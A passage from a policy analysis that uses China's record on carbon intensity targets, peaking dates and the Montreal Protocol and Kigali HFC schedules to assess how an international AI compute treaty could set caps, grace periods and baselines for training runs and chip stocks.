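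AI compute has nothing comparable. Estimates of China's share differ by a factor of three, and the published drafts count operations in different ways. Before adopting a cap, governments would need to agree on units, learn to collect the data, and find out which figures the other side was willing to reveal. They would do all three if they had to report large clusters and training runs, even while remaining free to set their own limits.

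The United States recently showed how easily a habit of reporting can break. According to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has declined, for the first time, to send the country's emissions figures to the United Nations, and it also plans to close its domestic reporting programme. The United States was still a party to the UNFCCC at the time, and had been for more than three decades. Compute figures are also more sensitive than emissions figures, because they show a rival how much capacity a country's laboratories and armed forces have.

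The larger difficulty is time. China took twelve years to go from refusing even a voluntary target at Kyoto to announcing one before Copenhagen, and another five to name a peak year. If reporting habits took as long to lead to limits on AI, those limits would come far too late if the dangerous level is a few years away. A treaty could avoid the wait by setting a common ceiling on single training runs from the start and using national pledges only for the total stock of chips, where one country's excess doesn't cancel everyone else's restraint.

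## Intensity targets and peaking dates: limits that leave room to grow

Before Copenhagen, China announced that it would "endeavor to" lower its carbon intensity by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020. How many tonnes of emissions that target allowed depended on how fast the Chinese economy grew, and China promised nothing about growth.

### The arithmetic

Emissions equal economic output multiplied by carbon intensity. If output grows at a rate $g$ for $T$ years while intensity falls by a fraction $c$, emissions change by the factor

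$$\frac{E_T}{E_0} = (1+g)^T (1-c)$$

According to official figures, China's economy grew by an average of about 8.3 per cent a year from 2006 to 2020, so output in 2020 was 3.3 times its 2005 level. A 45 per cent cut in intensity therefore allowed emissions to reach 3.3 × 0.55, or about 1.8 times their 2005 level, and a 40 per cent cut allowed them to double. To keep emissions at their 2005 level, China would have had to cut intensity by about 70 per cent.

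The limit also moves with the economy. If growth had averaged 6 per cent a year, the same 45 per cent cut would have limited emissions to 1.3 times the 2005 level. This gives some protection to a government that cares most about growth, because a boom raises the limit. Other governments learn how much the target permitted only after the growth has happened.

In 2010 Bradley, who directed international climate policy at the World Resources Institute, told a US congressional commission that some sceptics thought China's target merely continued a two-decade trend of improving efficiency, while other critics thought it so ambitious that China would miss it. He considered the target significant but achievable. China had already cut its energy use per unit of output by nearly 15 per cent since 2005, partly by closing inefficient plants, and further gains would be harder.

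The Chinese government later reported that it had cut carbon intensity by 48.4 per cent by 2020. This beat the target, but official growth figures imply that China's emissions still rose by about 70 per cent. Beating the target doesn't prove that it was easy, since the policies behind it may have produced the result. But the pledge did not require China's emissions to fall.

### China's targets since 2009

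| Announced | Target | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | Exceeded, at 48.4% on official figures |
| 2014 | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | Tightened in 2020 |
| 2015 | Carbon intensity 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | Tightened in 2020 |
| 2020 | Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | Behind schedule on the original method |
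| 2020 | Carbon dioxide to peak before 2030 | Possibly achieved |
| 2020 | Carbon neutrality before 2060 | Too early to judge |
| 2025 | Greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Peak level still uncertain |

Until 2025, none of these targets set an emissions total for any year before 2060. The 2035 pledge was the first to promise an absolute cut within a decade, and it covers all greenhouse gases.

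China also sets intensity targets at home, in its five-year economic plans. The plan for 2021 to 2025 required an 18 per cent cut in intensity. The next plan reported a cut of 17.7 per cent, according to *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief analysis (Patel, 2026), so China narrowly missed the target on its own figures.

By the figures it had published each year, China missed the target by much more. Myllyvirta and Schäpe, in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, add up the annual reductions and get 12.4 per cent. The new total of 17.7 per cent uses a wider definition of carbon intensity, which counts emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making as well as from energy. Cement output had been falling along with the property market, so including it improved the result, but Myllyvirta and Schäpe find that the new definition cannot explain the whole difference. Given official economic growth figures, a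 12.4 per cent cut implies that emissions rose by 13 per cent over the five years, while a 17.7 per cent cut implies a rise of only 6 per cent.

The revision also makes the 2030 target look closer. The London School of Economics (LSE) calculates that after a cut of 12.4 per cent, China needed another 23 per cent by 2030 to reach 65 per cent below 2005. The plan for 2026 to 2030 requires 17 per cent. The official cut by 2020 was 48.4 per cent. If China meets the plan's target, the total by 2030 would be about 62.5 per cent under the original method, or 64.8 per cent with the revised figure for 2021 to 2025. In the second case, China could meet the pledge by slightly exceeding the plan's target. Patel quotes Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who calls the new target a "quiet recalibration".

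If output grows by 4.5 to 5 per cent a year, it rises by 25 to 28 per cent in five years, so a 17 per cent cut in intensity lets emissions rise by 3 to 6 per cent. At 3 per cent growth, the same target would require emissions to fall by about 4 per cent.

### The move towards a limit on total emissions

Chinese planners have been preparing for years to add a limit on total emissions to the existing limit on intensity, a system they call the dual control of carbon. The 2021–2025 plan introduced the idea of a cap but gave no figure. In July 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a work plan for building the system. Observers expected the 2026–2030 plan to include a figure for the cap, but it didn't.

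In July 2026, the State Council issued an action plan for peaking emissions. According to Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), it repeats the 17 per cent target and a goal of getting 25 per cent of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The environment ministry and 18 other departments issued a national climate plan the same month. Liu (2026), in *Q&A*, finds no major new targets in it.

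Provincial governments face tighter rules. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) reports that Beijing will judge each province on five control indicators, including its total carbon emissions and its coal and oil consumption. A province that fails any one of them is rated "unqualified", and the ratings count in decisions about officials' careers. From 2031, the national planning agency will also draw up an emissions-control plan at the start of each five-year period.

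Beijing is developing a system for setting absolute limits and testing it on the provinces, but it has not yet published a national cap. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told Patel that a national cap could still come before 2030. Even then, the cap would bind China internationally only if China also included it in a pledge.

### Whether emissions have peaked

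China's carbon dioxide emissions may already have peaked. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimates that they fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and by 0.5 per cent over the first nine months. By his figures, they have been flat or falling since March 2024.

The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, also expects emissions to fall in 2026, by 0.9 per cent. But People's Daily Online's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026) describes this fall as following two years of slow growth. That is consistent with Myllyvirta's figure for 2024, when a rebound early in the year raised his annual total by 0.8 per cent, as Howe reported for Reuters. For 2025, however, Myllyvirta estimates a fall of 0.3 per cent. These changes are so small that a revision to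 the coal statistics could move the peak by a year.

Some of the causes look lasting. In the third quarter, output from solar, wind and nuclear power grew more than twice as much as total electricity demand, and by September electric vehicles made up 67 per cent of passenger car sales. The conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also reduced oil use, but that effect may be temporary. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 4.6 per cent in China's emissions from oil. China is also still building coal power stations at a near-record rate, although the average station runs for fewer hours.

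The decline so far is smaller than the increase the five-year plan permits. If emissions rose by 3 per cent from their 2025 level, they would pass the 2024 high, and China could still keep its promise as long as they began falling again before 2030. The Independent's *China’s emissions have stopped rising for two years* also noted in February 2026 that a modest rebound could take emissions past their earlier record.

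### Why a peak without a maximum can reward delay

China's freedom to choose the height of its peak matters more once a later target refers back to that height. If $P$ is the peak and $r$ the promised cut, the amount allowed afterwards is

$$E_{2035} = (1-r)P$$

Every extra tonne at the peak therefore adds 0.90 to 0.93 tonnes to what China may emit in 2035. Liu cites an estimate of about 14 billion tonnes for China's greenhouse gas emissions in 2021, excluding land use. A 10 per cent cut would leave 12.6 billion tonnes if emissions peaked at 14 billion, and 13.5 billion if they peaked at 15 billion. If emissions rose by 7.5 per cent before peaking, a 7 per cent cut would only return them to their starting level.

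The incentive to raise the baseline is likely to affect only close decisions, such as whether to approve a power station now or later, because coal costs money and a government is unlikely to burn it just to raise the baseline. A station that opens before the peak raises the reference level and can then run for decades. Emissions have not risen since China announced its 2035 pledge, so there is no sign yet that it has exploited this incentive. Either a stated maximum or a base year already in the past, like the 2005 level that the United States used in 2014, would remove the incentive.

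### Compute per unit of GDP

Intensity targets and peaking dates would suit a country's total stock of AI chips better than single training runs. An intensity target would limit the country's computing capacity per unit of GDP.

Copying the climate numbers would limit compute much more tightly than it limited emissions, because carbon intensity was already falling in China when it made its first pledge, whereas compute per unit of GDP is rising steeply wherever companies are building large data centres. If a treaty required a 17 per cent cut in that ratio over five years, an economy growing at 5 per cent a year could expand its stock of chips by only 6 per cent in total, which is close to a freeze. A target that left real room to grow would have to let the ratio rise, perhaps doubling each year. Economic growth would then hardly affect the limit, since the stock could grow by a factor of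 2.1 a year with 5 per cent growth and 2.0 with none.

GDP would still matter for dividing compute between countries, and the choice of GDP measure would decide which country was allowed more. American GDP is about 1.5 times China's at market exchange rates, but China's is about a third larger after adjusting for price differences. If both countries had to observe the same ratio of compute to GDP, their compute limits would differ by the same proportions. On the survey figures, the United States now has about five times China's compute, so even limits based on market exchange rates would be a large relative gain for China.

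There is no good reason to use GDP as the denominator for a compute limit. GDP roughly tracks the activity that burns fuel, but it is much more loosely connected to how much AI compute a country needs. If AI raises GDP, it also loosens the limit. AI revenue or the number of users served would track AI activity more closely, but companies could inflate either. China recently revised a five-year result from 12.4 to 17.7 per cent despite having decades of statistics to draw on, and governments have not even agreed on a unit for compute.

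### Limits on yearly growth

A maximum growth rate avoids the denominator. Each country could expand its stock by no more than a fixed factor each year, with a higher factor for the country behind. If the leader starts with $G$ times the follower's stock, and the two may multiply their stocks by $a$ and $b$ a year, they reach parity after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (b/a)}$$

Suppose the leader starts with five times the follower's compute, and a treaty lets the leader double its stock each year and the follower quadruple its own. The ratio between them then halves every year, and they reach parity after about 2.3 years. With this starting gap, the parity date depends only on the ratio between the two growth factors, so treaties with very different growth limits could produce the same date. The table counts the follower's starting stock as 1 and the leader's as 5.

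| Leader's yearly factor | Follower's yearly factor | Years to parity | Each country's stock at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 1 (a freeze) | 2 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 8.2 |

In the first case, the two countries' combined stock rises from 6 units to 50. Such a treaty would end the inequality between them but barely restrain AI. Under the freeze, they reach parity on the same date with a combined stock of 10, but the United States would have to stop building while China caught up. The third case slows both countries and lets the United States keep its lead for longer, so it is easier to imagine as a compromise.

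Negotiators would have reason to dispute the size of the starting gap. By Epoch AI's chip counts, American companies hold roughly 13 times China's stock, so parity would take 3.7 years under the first set of factors. If allowances were multiples of the baseline stock, China would want its own stock counted as high as possible, but a low count would help it argue for a more generous factor. The treaty would also need to specify what happens at parity, because if the factors stayed in force for one more year, China would have twice the American stock.

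An allowance to quadruple its compute would also be of little use to China if it could not make or buy the chips.

### A peak year or a peak level

Setting a peak year without a maximum would work even worse for compute than for emissions. If a country's stock of compute grew fourfold a year, as the largest training runs have, it would grow by 11 per cent in 28 days. The country could therefore cancel out a promised cut of 10 per cent below its peak by peaking four weeks later. China's emissions were growing by less than 1 per cent a year when they flattened, so it would have had to delay its peak by more than a decade to cancel out the same cut.

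A peak level would give the other parties a number, such as a maximum total speed in operations per second. China's limit could be above its present stock, leaving it room to grow, and inspectors could compare the stock with the limit at any time, without waiting for GDP figures or for a peak to become visible afterwards. But China has been slowest to accept this kind of limit. It announced its first absolute cut in emissions about 18 months after they had stopped rising, and even then it gave no tonnage. Its AI compute is nowhere near a plateau, so judging by its climate record, Beijing would probably offer a growth rate or a date first.

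### Efficiency under a fixed limit

Efficiency helps a country meet an emissions limit. A factory that makes the same steel with less coal emits less, and each tonne it still emits does as much damage as before. Better algorithms, by contrast, weaken a compute limit because they let developers do more with the same chips.

If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite applied to a country's whole chip stock, a follower allowed to quadruple its chips each year could increase its capability twelvefold annually. The treaty would have to cut the leader's chip stock by two-thirds every year to hold the leader's capability constant.

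China could then catch up without any growth allowance. With a five-to-one gap, the American stock would shrink to China's size in about a year and a half, while better algorithms made China's unchanged stock five times as productive. These terms would be generous to China if its developers kept pace with the improvements in algorithms, but the United States would have to switch off two-thirds of its AI chips in the first year.

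## Later deadlines and generous baselines: the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment

China has avoided specifying a tonnage for its carbon dioxide emissions, but it accepted binding national limits on ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and on the refrigerants that replaced them under the Kigali Amendment in 2021. Under both agreements, China's final obligations are much the same as those of industrialised states, but its deadlines are later and its cuts are measured from baseline years that were still in the future when governments wrote the rules.

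### The grace period of 1987

The Montreal Protocol first controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in many fire extinguishers. The original text, in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Article 5*, allowed any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances per person a year to comply ten years later than the industrialised states. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports.

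A country using the grace period had to keep its consumption at or below 0.3 kilograms per person throughout. Once its controls began, it had to measure its cuts from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

With 1.1 billion people, China had a high ceiling of 330,000 tonnes a year. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) puts the world's yearly CFC output in the early 1970s at nearly 2 billion pounds, or about 900,000 tonnes. China's use alone could have grown to more than a third of that within the rules. Pfluger also cites projections in which growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil doubled the world's 1986 output even if all four kept to the protocol.

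A fixed threshold also treated similar countries differently. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) mentions a developing country, still outside the treaty, whose consumption per person left it between the rules for industrialised states and those for developing ones. Another developing country complained that its CFC quota had forced it to turn investors away.

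### Why China stayed out until 1991

Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstruct the dispute from interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would close CFC factories, most of which were new. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch, and that joining would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the protocol banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members.

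The ministries settled on a condition: China would stay out until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid. China could afford to wait, since it was the largest producer and consumer of these chemicals in the developing world and could expand quickly. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs. China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). (Pfluger dates China's signature a year too early.)

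Holding out got China the aid but no extra time, because the grace period was counted from the industrialised states' deadlines regardless of when a country joined. UNEP's *Annex A* gives the resulting dates for CFCs. Industrialised states froze their consumption in July 1989 and ended it in January 1996. China's group had to freeze its consumption in July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it in January 2010. The gap grew from ten years at the freeze to fourteen at the phase-out because the industrialised states brought their final date forward from 2000 to 1996.

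Fixed dates can also penalise a country for hesitating. China was slow to ratify the later amendments that covered methyl bromide, a pesticide its farmers used widely. As Zhao and Ortolano explain, developing countries had to freeze methyl bromide in 2002 and cut it by 20 per cent in 2005. If China joined in 2002, it would face the freeze at once, and joining later would leave it even less time to prepare for the cut.

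### What China did with the extra time

China's consumption grew fast during the grace period. From 1996 China was the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances, with 34 per cent of production and 30 per cent of consumption in 1997. Its share rose partly because the industrialised states had by then stopped making most of these chemicals.

China had also set voluntary targets for 1996, but production exceeded its target by 94 per cent and consumption by 65 per cent. Because 1996 was one of the three baseline years, the overshoot raised China's binding limit. Zhao and Ortolano blame weak administration and describe no plan to inflate the baseline. The environmental agency relied on vague circulars without penalties, and it left out the local bureaus that normally enforced its rules.

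They do report that industrial ministries had an incentive to overstate consumption, because higher figures could bring more aid. Local bureaus started checking companies' figures only in 1997, so for most of the baseline period the agency had no means of verifying the ministries' data.

China nevertheless met the 1999 freeze. According to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, it announced the end of CFC manufacture in July 2007, two and a half years early. Illegal production of one CFC appeared later. So China did not treat the grace period as a permanent exemption, but Zhao and Ortolano point out that complying with the ozone rules cost it little compared with acting on climate change, and that foreign aid reduced the cost further.

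### From the 2013 summit to Kigali

The first substitutes for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) then replaced both. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but a tonne of a common HFC can warm the climate as much as a thousand tonnes or more of carbon dioxide.

From 2009, several governments proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. China, India and Brazil resisted for years, arguing that gases which did not harm the ozone layer belonged in the climate talks. The forum mattered to them because developing countries had no binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol but would face cuts with deadlines under the Montreal Protocol.

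China's position changed in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California. They agreed to work with other countries to phase down HFCs using the Montreal Protocol's expertise and institutions, while leaving emissions reporting to the UNFCCC. That September they backed a formal negotiating group, and in November 2015 the protocol's parties agreed in Dubai to aim for an amendment in 2016.

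The talks then turned to dates. India had proposed a baseline of 2028 to 2030 for developing countries and a freeze in 2031, far later than many others wanted. The parties resolved the disagreement by dividing developing countries into two groups. According to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, delegates reached agreement at 7.45 a.m. on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night.

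The official reason for the later group was heat, since some alternatives to HFCs work less well at very high temperatures. EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment*, a page from a European industry body, lists the group's ten members: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Heat can't be the whole explanation, because some of the hottest countries in Africa joined China in the earlier group. India had also bargained hard for more time, and a separate group gave it some without delaying China's schedule.

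The United States Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, even though it gave China later deadlines. In 1997, by contrast, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty that exempted developing countries. In a separate vote in 2022 that nobody opposed, senators instructed the government to seek an end to China's treatment as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. Two-thirds of the Senate was still willing to accept a later deadline for China, provided it was binding.

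### The Kigali schedules

The table shows the main schedules. UNEP's *Article 2J* gives the schedule for developed states, and the current wording of UNEP's *Article 5* gives those for the other two groups. Five former Soviet states, including Russia, have a slightly easier start than other developed states.

| | Developed states | China's group | India's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC consumption in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
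| plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at the baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| 10% below baseline | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 20% below | | | 2037 |
| 30% below | | 2035 | 2042 |
| 40% below | 2024 | | |
| 50% below | | 2040 | |
| 70% below | 2029 | | |
| 80% below | 2034 | 2045 (final) | |
| 85% below | 2036 (final) | | 2047 (final) |

China reaches an 80 per cent cut eleven years after the developed states, and its later baseline is just as valuable as its later dates. When the baselines were agreed in 2016, developed states could no longer change their consumption in their baseline years, 2011 to 2013, while China's baseline years were still four to six years away. According to UNEP, world HFC consumption was then growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, which over five years would multiply it by between 1.6 and 2. The CFC rules had followed the same pattern, with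 a baseline of 1986 for developed states and 1995 to 1997 for developing ones.

The baseline includes HCFCs because countries were phasing them out and many users would switch to HFCs. A baseline that counted only existing HFC use would have left no room for those users. The 65 per cent figure matches the share of their HCFC baseline that developing countries could still consume from 2020 under a separate schedule. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that China's group consumed an average of only 41 per cent of its HCFC baseline in 2020 to 2022 (EIA 2026). This implies that more than a third of the HCFC allowance corresponded to no actual use.

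### Why a 10 per cent cut can allow growth

Let $H$ be a country's average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, $B$ its baseline, and $s$ the share of the baseline that comes from the HCFC component. Then $H = (1-s)B$, and the limit for 2029 compares with the earlier consumption as follows:

$$\frac{0.9B}{H} = \frac{0.9}{1-s}$$

A country can meet the 10 per cent cut while using more HFCs than before if the HCFC component makes up more than 10 per cent of its baseline. In Brazil the component is 27 per cent, and the country's 2029 target is 23 per cent above its earlier consumption. Uganda's target is 2 per cent below its earlier consumption, because the component there is only 8 per cent.

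EIA examined the 84 national plans for reducing HFCs that the Multilateral Fund had approved and found that 69 of them (82 per cent), like Brazil's, set a 2029 target above the country's average consumption in 2020 to 2022. Countries can consume less than their plans permit. In 2024, Brazil consumed 18 per cent less than its 2020–2022 average, and Thailand consumed 24 per cent less.

China's own HFC consumption is well below its limit. EIA reports in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's* that China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, or 85 per cent of its limit, and could still increase consumption by 45.2 million tonnes after the 2029 cut. These figures imply a baseline of about 905 million tonnes. EIA describes the headroom as 15 per cent of the limit, which allows growth of almost 18 per cent from 2023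 consumption.

| From | Limit as a share of baseline | China's limit (million tonnes CO₂-equivalent) | Compared with 2023 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 905 | 18% above |
| 2029 | 90% | 815 | 6% above |
| 2035 | 70% | 634 | 18% below |
| 2040 | 50% | 453 | 41% below |
| 2045 | 20% | 181 | 76% below |

Until 2035, the amendment does not require China to consume less than it did in 2023. The American consumption limit for 2026 is 181.5 million tonnes, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025). China's limit that year is five times as high and does not fall to the current American level until 2045.

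### Quotas, bans and measured emissions

The Chinese government divides its allowance among companies through yearly quotas. It raised the total HFC production quota for 2026 to 797,845 tonnes, 5,963 more than in 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese household appliance association. These figures are in tonnes of gas, so they aren't directly comparable with the limits in the table, which are in carbon dioxide equivalents.

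The increase looks smaller when the gases are weighted by their warming effect, because the government added quota for three weaker gases and cut it mainly for two much stronger ones. By the treaty's warming values, the changes CHEAA lists add up to an increase of only about 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The quotas seem to restrict supply. HFC prices rose throughout 2024 and 2025, and CHEAA says the government raised the 2026 quota partly to relieve appliance makers.

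China's national plan for 2025 to 2030 repeats the 10 per cent cut that Kigali requires by 2029, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China releases 2025–2030 national plan for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, but China has gone further on some products. The plan bans HFCs in new refrigerators and freezers from January 2026. From 2029, manufacturers may not make room air conditioners, except for export, with refrigerants whose warming effect is more than 750 times that of carbon dioxide, according to IGSD's *China Issues National Plan to Strengthen the Management of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2025). This limit will change little, because almost all room air conditioners sold in China already use HFC-32, which has a value of 675.

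Researchers used air measurements from a station at Changdao, in northern China, to estimate that Chinese emissions of three major HFCs reached 206.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2022, more than a fifth of the world total. The 2005 figure was 7.1 million, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. Emissions lag behind consumption because gas leaks from an air conditioner over many years and often escapes when someone scraps it. Equipment filled under today's generous limit will still be leaking when the limit is much lower.

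### What the amendment achieves anyway

UNEP credits the Kigali schedules with preventing more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The first figure looks too high. UNEP projects that without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. A straight-line rise would total about 86 billion tonnes, so the amendment would have to prevent nearly all HFC emissions from the start. The warming estimate has better support. The World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment, which EFCTC cites, projects that HFCs will cause 0.04°C of warming in 2100 under the amendment, compared with 0.3 to 0.5°C without controls.

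China accounts for a large part of the benefit. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Climate benefits from China's adherence to the Kigali Amendment*, estimate that its compliance will prevent 18.9 billion tonnes of emissions by 2060 and lower the global temperature by just over 0.03°C when the effect is greatest. They compare this with a future in which China adopts no new policies, so they probably overstate the amendment's effect somewhat.

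The generous baseline reduces the benefit but does not cancel it. If the parties had set China's baseline at its 2023 consumption and kept the same percentage cuts, its total allowance from 2024 to 2060 would have been about 2.7 billion tonnes smaller. That is roughly a seventh of the saving that Wu and colleagues estimate, although allowances and emissions are not quite the same. The other governments accepted the generous baseline in return for a binding schedule that ends with an 80 per cent cut, which was a good trade for a gas whose damage accumulates over decades.

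UNEP also notes that HFC consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, well before their first cuts, and calls this a significant achievement. It may be, but 2022 was also the last year in which extra consumption could raise the baseline, and therefore the limits, for China's group. If some companies and governments had bought or produced more than they needed while it still counted toward the baseline, one would expect consumption to fall in 2023.

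### How much an extra tonne was worth

Countries had an incentive to inflate their baselines. One extra tonne of HFCs consumed in 2021 raised a country's three-year average by a third of a tonne. For China's group, that third counts in full during the five-year freeze, then at 90 per cent for six years, 70 per cent for five and 50 per cent for another five. By the end of 2044, the extra tonne will have allowed the country to consume about 5.5 more tonnes.

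China limited this incentive partway through the baseline period. On 28 December 2021 it froze its production capacity for five widely used HFCs, two years before Kigali required a freeze on production, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Companies could still increase output from existing plants in 2022, but they could no longer add capacity for these gases.

India's group, which includes the United Arab Emirates, is still in its baseline years. The Emirates reported consumption of 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, the first of those years. This is the second-highest figure among developing countries, after China's, and more than 20 per cent above India's and Brazil's combined. EIA calls the growth extraordinary. The figures don't show the motive, and a trading hub may import gas for many reasons, but the growth will give the country a higher limit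 from 2028.

Bad records can distort a baseline even when nobody is trying to. Belize asked to revise its HFC data, which would cut its baseline from 502,263 tonnes to 163,150.

### A grace period for training runs

The same delay allows far more growth when the controlled quantity grows as fast as AI compute. If something grows by a factor of $a$ each year, a delay of $d$ years lets it grow by a factor of $a^d$. HFCs were growing at 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, and at that rate a ten-year delay would have let consumption grow by a factor of between 2.6 and 4. Training compute, growing fourfold a year, would increase that much in eight to twelve months. If it grew fivefold a year, a ten-year delay would let it grow by a factor of nearly ten million. No country could afford a training run that large, so a ten-year grace period would in practice impose no limit.

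Suppose a treaty capped training runs at the size of the largest American run, and China was $L$ years behind when the cap took effect. If its developers kept growing at the same rate during the grace period, their largest run would reach this multiple of the cap:

$$R = a^{\,d-L}$$

The table uses the estimate by Scher and colleagues that China was about six months behind.

| Grace period | Largest Chinese run as a multiple of the cap, at fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
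|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 8 | 11 |
| 5 years | 512 | about 1,400 |
| 10 years | about 520,000 | about 4.4 million |

A six-month grace period would let China catch up with the country that had stopped, and a longer one would let it move ahead. Even if Chinese developers were a full year behind, a two-year grace period would let them reach four or five times the cap, if they had enough chips.

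Under the stricter drafts, a later deadline for China would also defeat the purpose of the treaty, because DeepSeek-V3 already exceeds their compute limit and Chinese developers could keep training above it. Ten more years of Chinese CFCs did somewhat more damage to the ozone layer, and the parties could weigh that damage against the value of having China in the treaty. Parties to an AI treaty could not weigh the risk the same way if a single training run during the delay might cause the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

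Extra time suits administrative duties better than it suits the cap. A treaty could give China 240 days to register and inspect its data centres, double the 120 days that Scher and colleagues propose, while applying the ban on large runs from the first day. This would still carry some risk, since an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete more than 900 runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP in the additional 120 days. The other parties would probably want the largest clusters registered and inspected first.

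A limit on the national stock of chips leaves more room for a grace period, especially if it copies the ceiling in the original Article 5. Suppose the United States froze its stock, and China, with a fifth as much, could keep building for five years but never exceed the American level. If China's stock tripled every year, it would reach the ceiling after about a year and a half and would then have to stop growing. Without the ceiling, China would finish the five years with almost 49 times the American stock. With a ceiling in the treaty, negotiators could allow a long delay because its length would no longer determine how much compute China ended up with.

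The treaty should also set deadlines as calendar dates, as the Montreal Protocol does. If each country's grace period started when it joined, a government could stay out, build as much as it liked and then claim the full grace period.

### A later baseline for chip stocks

If a country's stock of compute triples each year, a baseline set two years later is nine times as large. Suppose a treaty froze each country's stock at its baseline, measured now for the United States and in two years for China. The United States would start with five units to China's one, but the treaty would freeze it at five and China at nine. Setting China's baseline about 18 months after the American one would be enough for parity. If Epoch AI's chip counts are right and the gap is about 13 to one, parity would require a delay of about two years and four months. China's HFC baseline came nine years after that of the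 developed states. At this rate of growth, a stock of chips would multiply nearly 20,000 times in nine years.

Averaging over several years, as Kigali does, would do little to stop a country from substantially raising its compute baseline with one burst of building just before the baseline period closed. If a stock of compute triples each year, it measures 1, 3 and 9 units in three successive years, and the last year supplies 69 per cent of the total. HFCs were growing at 10 to 15 per cent a year, so each of the three years counted almost equally.

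Inflating a baseline also costs less with chips than it did with refrigerants. A company that produced unneeded HFCs had to store the gas or sell it at a low price. A company that buys chips a year early can earn money from them that year and still has them when the baseline period ends. If the limit is in operations per second, the allowance also outlasts the chips, so the company can later replace them with newer ones up to the same total. Both governments would know this during the negotiations. An announcement that stocks in 2028 would determine each country's permanent limit would probably cause the largest wave of data-centre construction yet.

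A future baseline would at least reward disclosure. A government that wanted a high limit would have to declare its chips, including any smuggled past American export controls. China would find that awkward, but hiding them would reduce its allowance. Governments would also gain by declaring chips that didn't exist or didn't work, much as China's industrial ministries had reason to overstate their use of CFCs. Inspectors would therefore need to count the chips before anyone agreed on the baseline.

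As with emissions, a base date that has already passed, such as the end of 2025, would remove the incentive to build more before signing. China would object that American export controls have limited its compute stock since October 2022, and that the treaty would make their effect permanent. This objection is reasonable, and the HCFC component of the Kigali baseline suggests an answer. That component gave developing countries room to grow, but its size depended on their HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010, so no government could enlarge it by using more HFCs. A compute treaty could similarly take each country's stock at the end of 2025 and add a fixed amount to China's. If China had one unit and the United States five, an addition of 1.5 would give China half the American limit. The two governments would still have to negotiate the size of the addition, but only once, before signing, and neither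 could improve its position by building more data centres during the talks.

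## Per-capita and historical measures of a fair share

The ozone treaties measured each country's cuts from what it was already using. Another approach starts by working out each country's fair share. How that share is measured matters a great deal to China, which emits more per year than any other country but has emitted less per person since 1850 than the world average.

### The measures

Let $E_t$ be the emissions inside a country's borders in year $t$, and $P_t$ its population. $X_t$ is the part of $E_t$ that comes from making exports, and $M_t$ is what other countries emit making the goods the country imports.

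| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
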